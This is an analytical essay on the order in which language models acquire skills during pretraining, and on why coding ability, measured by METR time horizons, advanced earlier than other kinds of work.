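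It is difficult to use fine-tuning to determine when a model acquired a skill, because fine-tuning can teach the skill as well as reveal it. When a few hundred examples are enough, the model had probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, but after a large training set it is harder to tell whether the skill came from pretraining or fine-tuning. A fair comparison between two skills would use the same amount of fine-tuning and equally careful prompting for both, and would also report the results without fine-tuning.

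More recent work looks for other early signs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a measure that can detect very small chances of solving a problem, and so can show progress in small models before they pass an ordinary test. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks a component inside the model that attends to the previous token. A model needs this component before it can copy repeated sequences. In one open model, the component had formed by 8 billion training tokens, and the copying ability passed its threshold at 12 billion. In another, the figures were 1 billion and 21 billion. Both results matched a prediction, registered in advance, that the component would come first. However, Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found nearly all such warning signs by looking back over finished training runs, and that forecasts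 for broader capabilities are still undeveloped.

### Why tokens and game steps give no shared clock

Researchers usually measure a language model's training in tokens and a game-playing agent's in steps, and the two units can't be converted into each other. During pretraining, the model learns from every token, because the text supplies the correct next token. A step is an action the agent chose itself, and the reward for it may not come until the game ends many steps later.

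The designer also largely decides the size of a step. A simulated robot that chooses an action 60 times a second takes four times as many steps per minute of movement as one that chooses 15 times a second. The amount of computation per token or step varies too. By the formula above, training on one token takes about 6 billion operations for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 600 billion for a model with 100 billion. An agent's step may need a single pass through a small network or a search through many possible moves. So if a language model learned to check its work after a billion tokens and an agent did so after a billion steps, they did not necessarily learn it equally fast.

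### Three readings of the claim

The idea that language models gain self-improvement skills early has at least three meanings, and each needs different evidence.

The equal-compute reading is that language models reach these skills with less training compute than agents trained from scratch. For a skill s and a threshold θ, it says that

C_LM(s, θ) < C_RL(s, θ),

where the two quantities are the compute that a language model and an agent trained from scratch need to pass the threshold. To test it, researchers would give both systems the same task and let the agent practise the relevant skill, for instance in an environment where it could write and run programs. They would count all the computing involved, including any used to simulate the environment or to generate synthetic text. If the language model passed after 10²² operations and the agent still failed after 10²³, that would support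 the claim. An agent that stopped at 10²¹ would show nothing either way, and one that passed at 10²¹ would refute the claim for that skill.

Measurements of compute don't include the work of the people who wrote the pretraining text. Confirming the equal-compute reading would therefore show that a developer who already has the text can use pretraining to give a model these skills with little compute, but not that predicting text is a better way to learn than trial and error when both start with the same information.

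The rank reading compares the order in which skills appear instead of the amount of training they take. On this reading, the claim is that self-improvement skills come earlier in a language model's sequence of skills than in that of an agent trained from scratch. The comparison doesn't need a common unit of training, since we can order the language model's skills by tokens and the agent's by steps. But it does need a fair list of skills. Suppose coding is the tenth of 50 skills that a language model acquires, while the nearest equivalent is the fifth of eight for an agent. Coding then comes 20 percent of the way through one list, and its equivalent comes 63 percent of the way through the other. If we add 40 easy language tasks that the model learned before coding, coding becomes the fiftieth of 90 skills, or 56 percent of the way through, and most of the difference disappears.

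A good test would choose the list of skills in advance, include only skills that both kinds of system could learn, and repeat the comparison with several systems and thresholds. The rank reading would be supported if self-improvement skills consistently came earlier in the language models' orders than in the other systems', and it would fail if they came at the same point or later. Some skills, such as AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning, have no exact match in a language model, so researchers could reasonably pair them differently.

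The before-generality reading, which concerns only language models, is that they gain self-improvement skills before general capability, meaning competence across most of the cognitive tasks people do, including those people find easy. A model that could reliably improve the training of its successor while failing at many ordinary tasks would confirm this reading for that skill. The reading would be wrong if models acquired the skill only after becoming broadly competent. The order could differ between skills, so evidence about coding would not establish when models acquire research judgement.

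This reading depends heavily on what counts as general. If a general system must be able to do every cognitive task, including AI research, it cannot be general before it can do AI research, so the claim could hardly be false. If it must only do most tasks, a model might do nearly everything else, and so count as general, while still choosing poor experiments. The comparison also requires researchers to put equal effort into eliciting both kinds of capability. If they tested coding with tools, a carefully built scaffold and many attempts, but tested everyday tasks with a single plain prompt, coding could appear to come earlier only because they had worked harder to elicit it.

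## The order in which skills appear during pretraining

A language model starts pretraining with random weights and produces random tokens. After training on a few hundred billion tokens, it can translate words and do simple arithmetic. Researchers have tracked this change by comparing models' predictions with simple word statistics and by testing checkpoints on long lists of small skills.

### From frequent words to sentences

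In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter model from different random starts and saved 222 checkpoints of each. After 100 training steps, 99.8 percent of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, or 33 million tokens, the models repeated short common phrases, and 86.5 percent of their completions contained "of the first". By 10,000 steps they mostly finished sentences coherently, and by a million steps they could write several coherent sentences in a row.

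An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text. A 1-gram model uses only the word's overall frequency, and a 2-gram model also uses the word just before it. The five language models' predictions were closest first to those of a 1-gram model, then a 2-gram model, and so on up to a 5-gram model. They learned which words are common before they learned which words go together. Some individual predictions improved and later got worse, but these changes were similar across training runs. The learning curve for a given word in its context was typically closer to the same word's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 percent of other examples.

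Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for the same pattern in 1,418 checkpoints. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two architectures, Mamba and RWKV, that differ from the usual transformer. For each checkpoint, the researchers fitted the probability that the model gave to a word w with the formula

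log p(w) ≈ a + b₁F + b₂G + b₃S,

where F is the logarithm of the word's frequency, G is the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, and S measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. The weight on frequency, b₁, rises first. It then falls while the weight on 5-grams rises, and finally all the weights settle down.

At its peak, the formula accounted for between 86 and 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when models relied most on word frequency. The share then fell, but it stayed above half even for the largest models. Every model went through the same phases, but at different times. Larger models in the Pythia family, a set of open models that researchers often use for such studies, generally reached them sooner, while in another family the larger model reached them later.

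Michaelov and colleagues conclude that next-word prediction may shape these phases more than the architecture or the data. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV is weaker, because those models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Word statistics also stop being a good guide at about the point where the more interesting skills begin. The formula fitted the larger Pythia models least well in the last phase, when they started to beat the smaller ones on standard tests.

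### The order of 91 skills

Liu and colleagues tested skills directly in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 91 tasks, 53 simple ones and 38 composites of simpler ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running" or to name the capital of a country. A composite task might be to turn "run" into "RUNNING", or to translate "hola" into English and write the result backwards, which gives "olleh". They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training. In the main comparison, they counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint that got more than 80 percent of the answers exactly right.

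The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families. The paper's text lists nine of them, but its main table of results has a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, so it compares 45 pairs. The skills emerged in roughly this order:

| Stage | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Early | Simple changes to text, finding facts in a passage, working out whom a pronoun refers to | b → B |
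| Later | Logic, simple world knowledge | Afghanistan → Kabul |
| Last | Multi-step arithmetic, more complex reasoning | Start with 10, subtract 3, multiply by 4 → 28 |

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's places in the two lists. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. If two models learn five skills in the same order except that the first and second trade places, and so do the third and fourth, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

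Across the 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. This is strong agreement for models that different organisations trained on different data, but in a list of 91 tasks, a correlation of 0.81 still means that a task's positions in the two orders typically differ by about 16 places. We can therefore be fairly confident that copying comes well before multi-step arithmetic, but much less confident about the order of two skills that are close together on the list.

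Some of the agreement also comes from skills that the models never learned. Liu and colleagues put all such tasks in a tie at the end of a model's list, so the lists of two models that fail at the same hard tasks match there. This may help explain why similar size sometimes mattered more than shared family. The OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.92 with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

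The choice of threshold also matters, as it did with the invented scores for tasks A and B. In a separate comparison of nine models, the average correlation between two models' skill orders was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50 percent. The average dropped to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score, and one pair's orders were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09.

In a comparison of two models, a large change in the mix of code and prose in the training data left the order of these tasks mostly intact. Crystal and Amber each have 7 billion parameters and come from the same open project, LLM360, but Crystal's data leaned towards code and Amber's towards ordinary language. The correlation between their orders was 0.87, a little above average. Crystal's order was even closer to that of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, at 0.92. The comparison of Crystal and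 Amber covers only two models, though, and provides little evidence about skills that the tasks don't test.

### Which self-improvement skills the tests cover

None of the 91 tasks involves writing a program. The closest are mechanical operations such as reversing a word or doing three steps of arithmetic. Programming requires following steps like these, but a model that can follow them may still be unable to write code, so we can't tell from the study where coding falls in the order. The study also has no tasks on running experiments or choosing research questions.

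A few tasks involve checking. In one, the model reads a rule and a fact, such as "If it rains, the ground gets wet" and "It rains", and decides whether a conclusion follows. Logic tasks like this emerged after the simple operations on text and before multi-step arithmetic. The skill they test is plausibly part of checking one's own work, but the model is judging statements that someone else wrote, so it might do well and still miss errors in its own answers.

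The evidence is better for a basic form of learning from context. Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to be solvable from examples in the prompt, and a model that couldn't use those examples would have struggled with most of the tasks. Some ability to pick up a pattern from context must therefore come early.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia models from many random starts and found that their answers to multiple-choice questions stopped looking random after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Earlier research had found that induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, form at around 2.5 billion tokens. If learning from context counts as a self-improvement skill, its simplest form appears within the first one percent of a 300-billion-token training run. However, repeating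 a pattern is much simpler than learning a research method from a few examples.

### Skills that text uses often

One explanation for the shared order is that some skills are useful for predicting text far more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the assumption that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, and a model either has it or lacks it. They also assume that training produces the most useful quanta first, and that the frequency of use follows a power law. If we number the quanta from the most used to the least used, the chance that predicting a token calls for quantum k is

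pₖ = c / k^(α+1),

where c and α are constants. Finally, they suppose that the time it takes to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/pₖ, so a skill that text calls for half as often takes twice as long.

Suppose a model needs to use a skill a million times to learn it. It would then take a billion tokens to learn a skill that comes up once every thousand tokens, and a trillion to learn one that comes up once every million, even if the second skill is no harder. With this invented number, the 15.1 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining would be enough to learn skills that come up at least once every 15 million tokens or so.

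Rare skills also make little difference to a model's average loss. From the scores of Pythia models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083. With that value, learning ten times as many quanta takes about twelve times as many training steps but lowers the part of the loss that training can remove by only 17 percent. A small drop in loss late in training could therefore come with many new skills.

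Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which of the model's weights mattered for each prediction. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is only rough support. For most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes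 instead of jumping once. If the theory is right, each of these predictions must draw on several quanta. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

The formula for learning time is also open to question. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls as training continues. It proposes an alternative "Domino" model but does not present that as a full description either. A skill's frequency may be a good guide to whether models learn it early or late, but not to exactly when.

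If frequency does govern the order, we could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, as Michaud and colleagues suggest. Research judgement might then appear late largely regardless of its difficulty. Scientific papers mostly describe the experiments people ran, with much less about the ones they considered and rejected, so telling the two apart may seldom help a model predict ordinary text.

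### Parts before wholes

In the quantization model, skills are independent, which Michaud and colleagues recognise as a simplification. A model can hardly give the French word for "hello" in capitals if it can't translate the word or write capitals. Liu and colleagues predicted that composite skills would emerge no earlier than their parts. Of the 76 composite cases they checked, 54 fit this prediction. In 19, the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 before both.

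All three strong exceptions involved the "first letter" task. In Liu and colleagues' example, the simple version is to give the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use single words, such as "AFGHANISTAN". The simple version may therefore have been harder than the composite ones. If so, these exceptions reflect how the researchers built the tasks and don't show that models can learn a composite skill before its components.

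The 54 cases that fit the rule are weaker evidence than they look. A composite that a model never learns can't emerge before its parts, and composites that involved writing words backwards usually scored zero throughout training. The 80 percent threshold also favors the rule. A model that gets each of two steps right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 64 percent of the time. It would reach the threshold on each part but not on the composite, even if combining the steps took no extra learning.

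The result also fits the frequency explanation. Any text that requires the whole skill also requires its parts, so the parts are needed at least as often. A model that learned skills in order of how often they are needed would therefore tend to learn the parts first, even if it didn't need them to learn the whole.

Models' internal activity provides some evidence that the dependence is real. Liu and colleagues recorded this activity while a model did each task correctly. They then left out one composite task and predicted its learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions matched the shape of the real curves fairly well, accounting on average for 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks, the average error grew in every model, by about 13 percentage points overall. Composite tasks seem to share something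 that their parts lack, perhaps the need to apply one operation to the result of another. The method requires the complete learning curves of the other tasks, so it can fill in a missing curve but can't forecast a training run that has barely started.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, showed models a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after each pleasant sentence and "bar" after each complaint, and asked for the label of a new sentence. Components in the middle layers attach each sentence's type to the label that follows it. Components in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's type with the stored types and copy the matching label. The second step depends on the first, because the upper components can't find a match until the middle ones have stored the types. Test scores alone can't establish this kind of dependence. However, the finding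 covers one mechanism on one kind of problem, and it describes how trained models work, not the order in which they learned the parts.

### Why the timing varies

Developers can change when skills appear by changing what a model learns from. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before giving it any ordinary text. It needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training to reach an average of 80 percent on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The advantage was largest for word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, so such training might change the order of some skills as well as make them all appear earlier. The study included only tasks on which at least one of its models reached 80 percent, so the result doesn't cover skills that none of them reached.

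Rearranging the same text has a smaller effect on the sequence. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, sorted the training data in three ways, such as from rare to common words, and compared each with a random order. They divided training into phases using measurements of the models' weights. Every arrangement led to the same sequence of phases, but the models spent different amounts of time in each. Because the phases describe changes in the weights, they don't directly show that particular skills appeared in the same order.

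A skill can also appear at different times when the data and the design stay the same. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten training runs of each of five Pythia sizes. The runs differed in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Some runs learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers much later than others of the same size, and some of the smaller models never did. At the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs of each size learned to do this.

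To learn the skill, the model had to find a few useful attention patterns among many possible ones. One attention head (a component with its own attention pattern) had to attend to the previous token, and another had to attend back to the token it should copy to continue the sequence. Patching such patterns into the preceding checkpoint makes the skill appear early, and patching more heads helps more. So the earlier model lacked the skill because it lacked these attention patterns, and the rest of it was already nearly ready.

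In an artificial version of the problem, a small model had to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three digits from an earlier string. It learned the rules for individual digits in sudden steps, in an order that varied with the random seed. All 16 rules came up equally often and involved the same number of digits, so neither frequency nor composition favoured any of them. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards the right digits, it learned almost immediately.

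Chance can determine whether a skill appears at all, as well as when. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a language model with 500 million parameters, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer in each, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With one mixture, some copies scored close to zero on the MMLU exam because they never learned to follow the multiple-choice format, while others did at least as well as guessing. Copies of a model three times as large consistently did at least as well as guessing. In separate experiments with addition, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even where the most common score jumped. A single series of models can therefore make a skill seem to require a certain size even when smaller models have a fair chance of learning it.

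### How a stable order can survive random timing

Skills can emerge in a stable broad order even if the timing of each is random, as long as they are far enough apart. For example, skill A might emerge at a random point between 5 and 15 billion tokens, and skill B between 50 and 150 billion. Each skill can emerge three times as late in one run as in another, but A always comes before B. A third skill, C, might emerge between 8 and 18 billion tokens. If the timings are independent and every point in each range is equally likely, C comes before A in about a quarter of runs, although A emerges earlier on average.

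The frequency explanation makes such a mixture likely. Some skills are useful a thousand times as often as others, and a random delay of a factor of three won't change which comes first. But skills with similar frequencies and no dependence between them could easily appear in either order. The typical difference of 16 places between two models' lists is consistent with this. But Liu and colleagues don't compare repeated runs of the same model, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from chance and how much from the models' sizes and training data.

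Averages hide some of the variation too. Van der Wal and colleagues used ten seeds at each of the same five Pythia sizes, and found that models of the same size reached similar overall scores, apart from two runs whose training was unstable. Their individual answers matched much less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

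which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For most of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four choices, where two models would agree 25 percent of the time by chance, this means that they gave the same answer to about 62 percent of questions. Two runs can thus reach the same score at about the same time by getting different questions right.

Differences in model size help reconcile the two sets of results. Baherwani and colleagues saw the most failures in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, while the smallest model in Liu and colleagues' study had 410 million. Larger models are more likely to learn elementary skills in every run, so chance has less effect on the order in which those skills appear. Baherwani and colleagues don't know whether the same randomness affects more sophisticated skills in models with more than a billion parameters.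 If it does, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would be greatest for skills that a model of a given size can only just learn. Developers would need several training runs to find out which of those skills usually comes first, and few can afford to train their largest model more than once.

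## Whether and why language models learn to code early

Coding could come early in two senses. A model might learn to program near the start of its training run, or AI systems might have become good at programming years before they became good at other work. One can be true without the other, and this is probably the case for large software tasks.

### Within a training run

Researchers usually test coding by giving a model a description of a small program, running the code it writes, and counting the answer as correct only if it passes every test. To find out when a model learns to code relative to other skills, they would score successive checkpoints this way and compare the results with scores on arithmetic, factual knowledge and common sense. The main studies of the order in which models learn skills do not make this comparison. Liu and colleagues' 91 tasks include no programming, and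 Du and colleagues tested their models on English and Chinese questions.

To write a program that doubles every even number in a list, a model must copy variable names exactly, follow a rule and put several steps in the right order. In Liu and colleagues' ordering, copying comes first and multi-step arithmetic last. If models learn component skills before the tasks that combine them, a model should be able to write such a program some time after it can copy. It might do so before it can do multi-step arithmetic, though. Programmers write the same routines again and again, and a model that has seen thousands of versions of one can reproduce it without being able to work out what it does. Models may therefore learn to write short, familiar programs fairly early and unfamiliar ones much later.

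The scoring rule can move coding a long way in either direction. Suppose a checkpoint solves a certain kind of programming problem on 5 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and if the attempts are independent, pass@20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With a threshold of 50 percent, the skill has emerged if measured by pass@20 but is far from emerging if measured by pass@1. A researcher who allowed 20 attempts at each program but only one answer to each common-sense question would make coding look like an early skill.

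Developers partly determine the order in which a model learns skills by choosing when it sees which data. Selected coding data tends to come late, in mid-training and, for the Laguna models, in supervised fine-tuning. A model is unlikely to learn to complete a large software project early in training if the examples come near the end. Sustained software work is therefore probably one of the later abilities to develop within a modern model's training run, even if the model could write short programs long before. The case that coding comes early rests mainly on the dates when successive models gained the ability, rather than on the order of learning within a single run.

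### The software series

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can handle. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured in human working time and serves as a measure of difficulty. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

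For tasks without multiple-choice answers, the curve has roughly the form

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β log₂(t/h))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are for the model. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on software and research tasks is about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed at about 77 percent of 25-minute tasks and 35 percent of 200-minute tasks. Individual tasks vary a good deal around the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

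Anthropic estimates that the horizon grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. This is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling every 3.2 months. Over roughly the same period, models' scores on SWE-bench, a test in which they fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks.

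*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Even people close to the measurements had expected less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40.

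Some of the growth is less impressive than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. The rise from four minutes to an hour and a half covered most of this range, so a modest gain in ability could have produced a large part of the rise.

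The longest time horizons are uncertain because there are too few long tasks. Cotra reports that the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly saturated the test. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis, so the speed of the trend is better established than any one horizon. Even the low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is about 80 times the four-minute horizon of two years earlier.

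### Coding compared with other work

A fast rise in coding shows that coding is early only if other abilities were behind. In its 2025 study of domains, METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people would need for the questions, and calculated horizons from published scores:

| Kind of work | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
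| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Coding was far ahead of computer use. If software time horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap in time horizon amounts to five or six doublings, or about two years, which agrees with METR's estimate of how far computer use was behind. But coding was not ahead of competition mathematics or difficult science questions. In the first half of 2025, models were good at a range of intellectual tasks with definite answers, including coding.

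The comparison also covers few domains. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks for abilities that look likely to improve soon. The comparison therefore shows that coding came before some other kinds of work, but not how many.

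Benchmark tasks also make models look more capable than they are in everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who attempt them know as little about the project as a new employee would. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of only running tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. A factor of 33 is nearly as large as the gap in horizons between software and computer use. We can't discount coding's lead by that factor, because benchmarks of computer use are artificial too, but the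 size of the lead in everyday work is quite uncertain.

### Code in the training text

Language models may learn to code early partly because programmers have published an enormous amount of their work online, including programs, bug reports, corrections, tests and long discussions of why something failed. If models first learn the skills that text uses most, as Michaud and colleagues propose, they should learn to code earlier because of this abundance. Suppose one token in 20 is code and a programming technique helps with one code token in 500, so that the technique comes up once every 10,000 tokens. If developers double the share of code, it comes up once every 5,000 tokens, and the model should learn it from half as much text.

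Code is also an unusually complete record of a job. A programmer's finished product is text, and a model can read all of it. Nurses write notes, but most of their work is never written down. Computer use leaves even less text, since hardly anybody writes down where they moved the mouse. This fits models' weak results on computer use. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks METR used, attributes 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. The lack of written records doesn't fully explain the weak results, though, because models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of the page as text.

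The abundance of code explains why models learned to code early better than it explains their later progress. Models' software horizon grew 180-fold in two years, but the supply of human-written code did not. The quantity of text also doesn't predict which skills reached similar levels. There is much less text about competition mathematics than about software, yet models had similar horizons for both.

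Developers can generate text where it is scarce, as the K2 Team did when it produced reasoning about code for K2-Horizon. So code is abundant partly because developers decided to make models good at coding, and we need to ask why they made that decision.

### Automatic checking

A computer can run a program and check its output against the correct one in seconds, at almost no cost and without human help. This makes coding well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs a great many scored attempts. By contrast, a developer who wants to reward good lesson plans must find someone to judge them or wait to see whether pupils learn from them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning.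 It adds that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

The timing fits. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. On this view, the boost was temporary because it came from scaling up a method that had started small. In November 2026 the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

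The new tasks in METR's November update also follow the pattern. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Like coding, both tasks consist of reading and writing text, but no program can check whether the answer is good. Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

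However, automatic checking alone can't explain coding's lead. A script can often confirm that a model has changed the right setting or filled in the right form, yet computer use was still far behind. Within coding, a model can run a test to find out whether a function works, but it has no quick way to find out whether it chose the right design for a system that will take months to build, and the goals of such projects are often vague. If easy checking were the main reason for coding's lead, the lead should shrink as software tasks get longer. METR's main series would be a poor test of this, because METR chose tasks that a program could score.

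The same property makes a skill easy to train and easy to measure. Models could have improved a good deal at writing fiction or giving advice without producing a clear trend on any benchmark, so some of coding's apparent lead may exist only because progress in coding is easier to measure. But models also did poorly on METR's judgement tasks, which people scored, and this suggests that part of the lead is real.

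### Whether code helps with other reasoning

Developers might include code in training data because it could make a model better at reasoning in general. Code is precise, and to predict later lines, a model has to account for how they depend on earlier ones. If this is why developers include code, models would learn to code early as a by-product of efforts to improve their other abilities.

To test whether training on code helps with other tasks, researchers can train two models that differ only in their data, with one getting code where the other gets the same amount of prose. They then compare the models on tasks that involve no code. If they added code without removing any prose, the first model would also get more training, and they couldn't tell whether the code or the extra training had helped.

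Cheng and colleagues' experiment with formal logic is close to this design. The logic training reduced the amount of text their model needed by far more than the training itself used, and it helped even with word forms, which have no obvious connection to logic. So it is plausible that code helps in a similar way. But the experiment used a small model and logic rather than code, and it tested elementary tasks rather than the reasoning that developers hope to improve. In the comparison of Crystal and Amber, the extra code left the order in which the models learned elementary skills largely unchanged.

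Even solid evidence that training on code improves other abilities would not directly explain why models learn to code early. If code raised every ability by the same amount, the order of abilities would stay the same, and if it mostly helped abilities other than coding, they would catch up with coding. The benefit can bring coding forward only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to use more code than they would want for programming alone. Coding, mathematics and science questions had similar horizons in 2025, which we would expect if they shared some underlying skill, but also if all they had in common was that a computer can check their answers.

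### Developers' priorities

AI companies employ many programmers and would benefit directly from a model that can program. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka builds on this to argue about the order in which models gain capabilities. He claims that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research and development, because success there speeds up whatever comes next. Until that acceleration runs into diminishing returns, he argues, other abilities are useful to these companies mainly for raising or earning money.

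Companies therefore keep trying to get models to do research tasks. Whenever models can do a little more of this work, somebody notices and uses the ability, so the automation of research proceeds fairly steadily and any delay reflects a real obstacle. In other fields, models can fall well short of what they could do because few people are trying to improve their performance. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models are "severely underelicited in tasks unrelated to AI R&D". Once companies have automated their own research, they will turn to other jobs and quickly make the improvements they had neglected, so a teacher or novelist would see little automation at first and then a lot in a short time.

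In Paleka's account, developers trained each system for a particular task before large-scale pretraining. Between about 2019 and 2023, they trained on broad internet text, and models improved at almost everything without anybody aiming for it. Since then, developers have again chosen what to improve, using carefully selected data and practice environments. Paleka thinks reinforcement learning will at some point generalise to tasks that nobody trained for, but he doubts that it will improve models as broadly as pretraining did, because the remaining abilities are more specialised and less related to each other.

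Paleka also gives a practical reason for the focus. Turning instructions into code, finding bugs and monitoring experiments take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can produce plenty of scored examples of each. They can also record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. An AI company's staff already do thousands of hours of expert programming, but it would have to look outside the company for expert teachers.

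If Paleka is right, the order in which capabilities appeared partly reflects what companies chose to fund rather than how models learn. With the same methods but different priorities, companies might have produced models that were competent at bookkeeping before coding.

This view does not easily explain research judgement. Choosing good experiments is as much a part of AI research as coding is, and companies have strong reasons to want models that can do it. If investment alone decided the order, the two skills should have improved together, but models remained much weaker at METR's judgement tasks than at software. Competition mathematics is a smaller problem for the view, since it takes up little of an AI researcher's day, yet models were about as good at it as at software. Self-driving provides similar evidence from outside the language-model industry, because Tesla had an obvious motive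 to improve it and progress was still several times slower than in coding.

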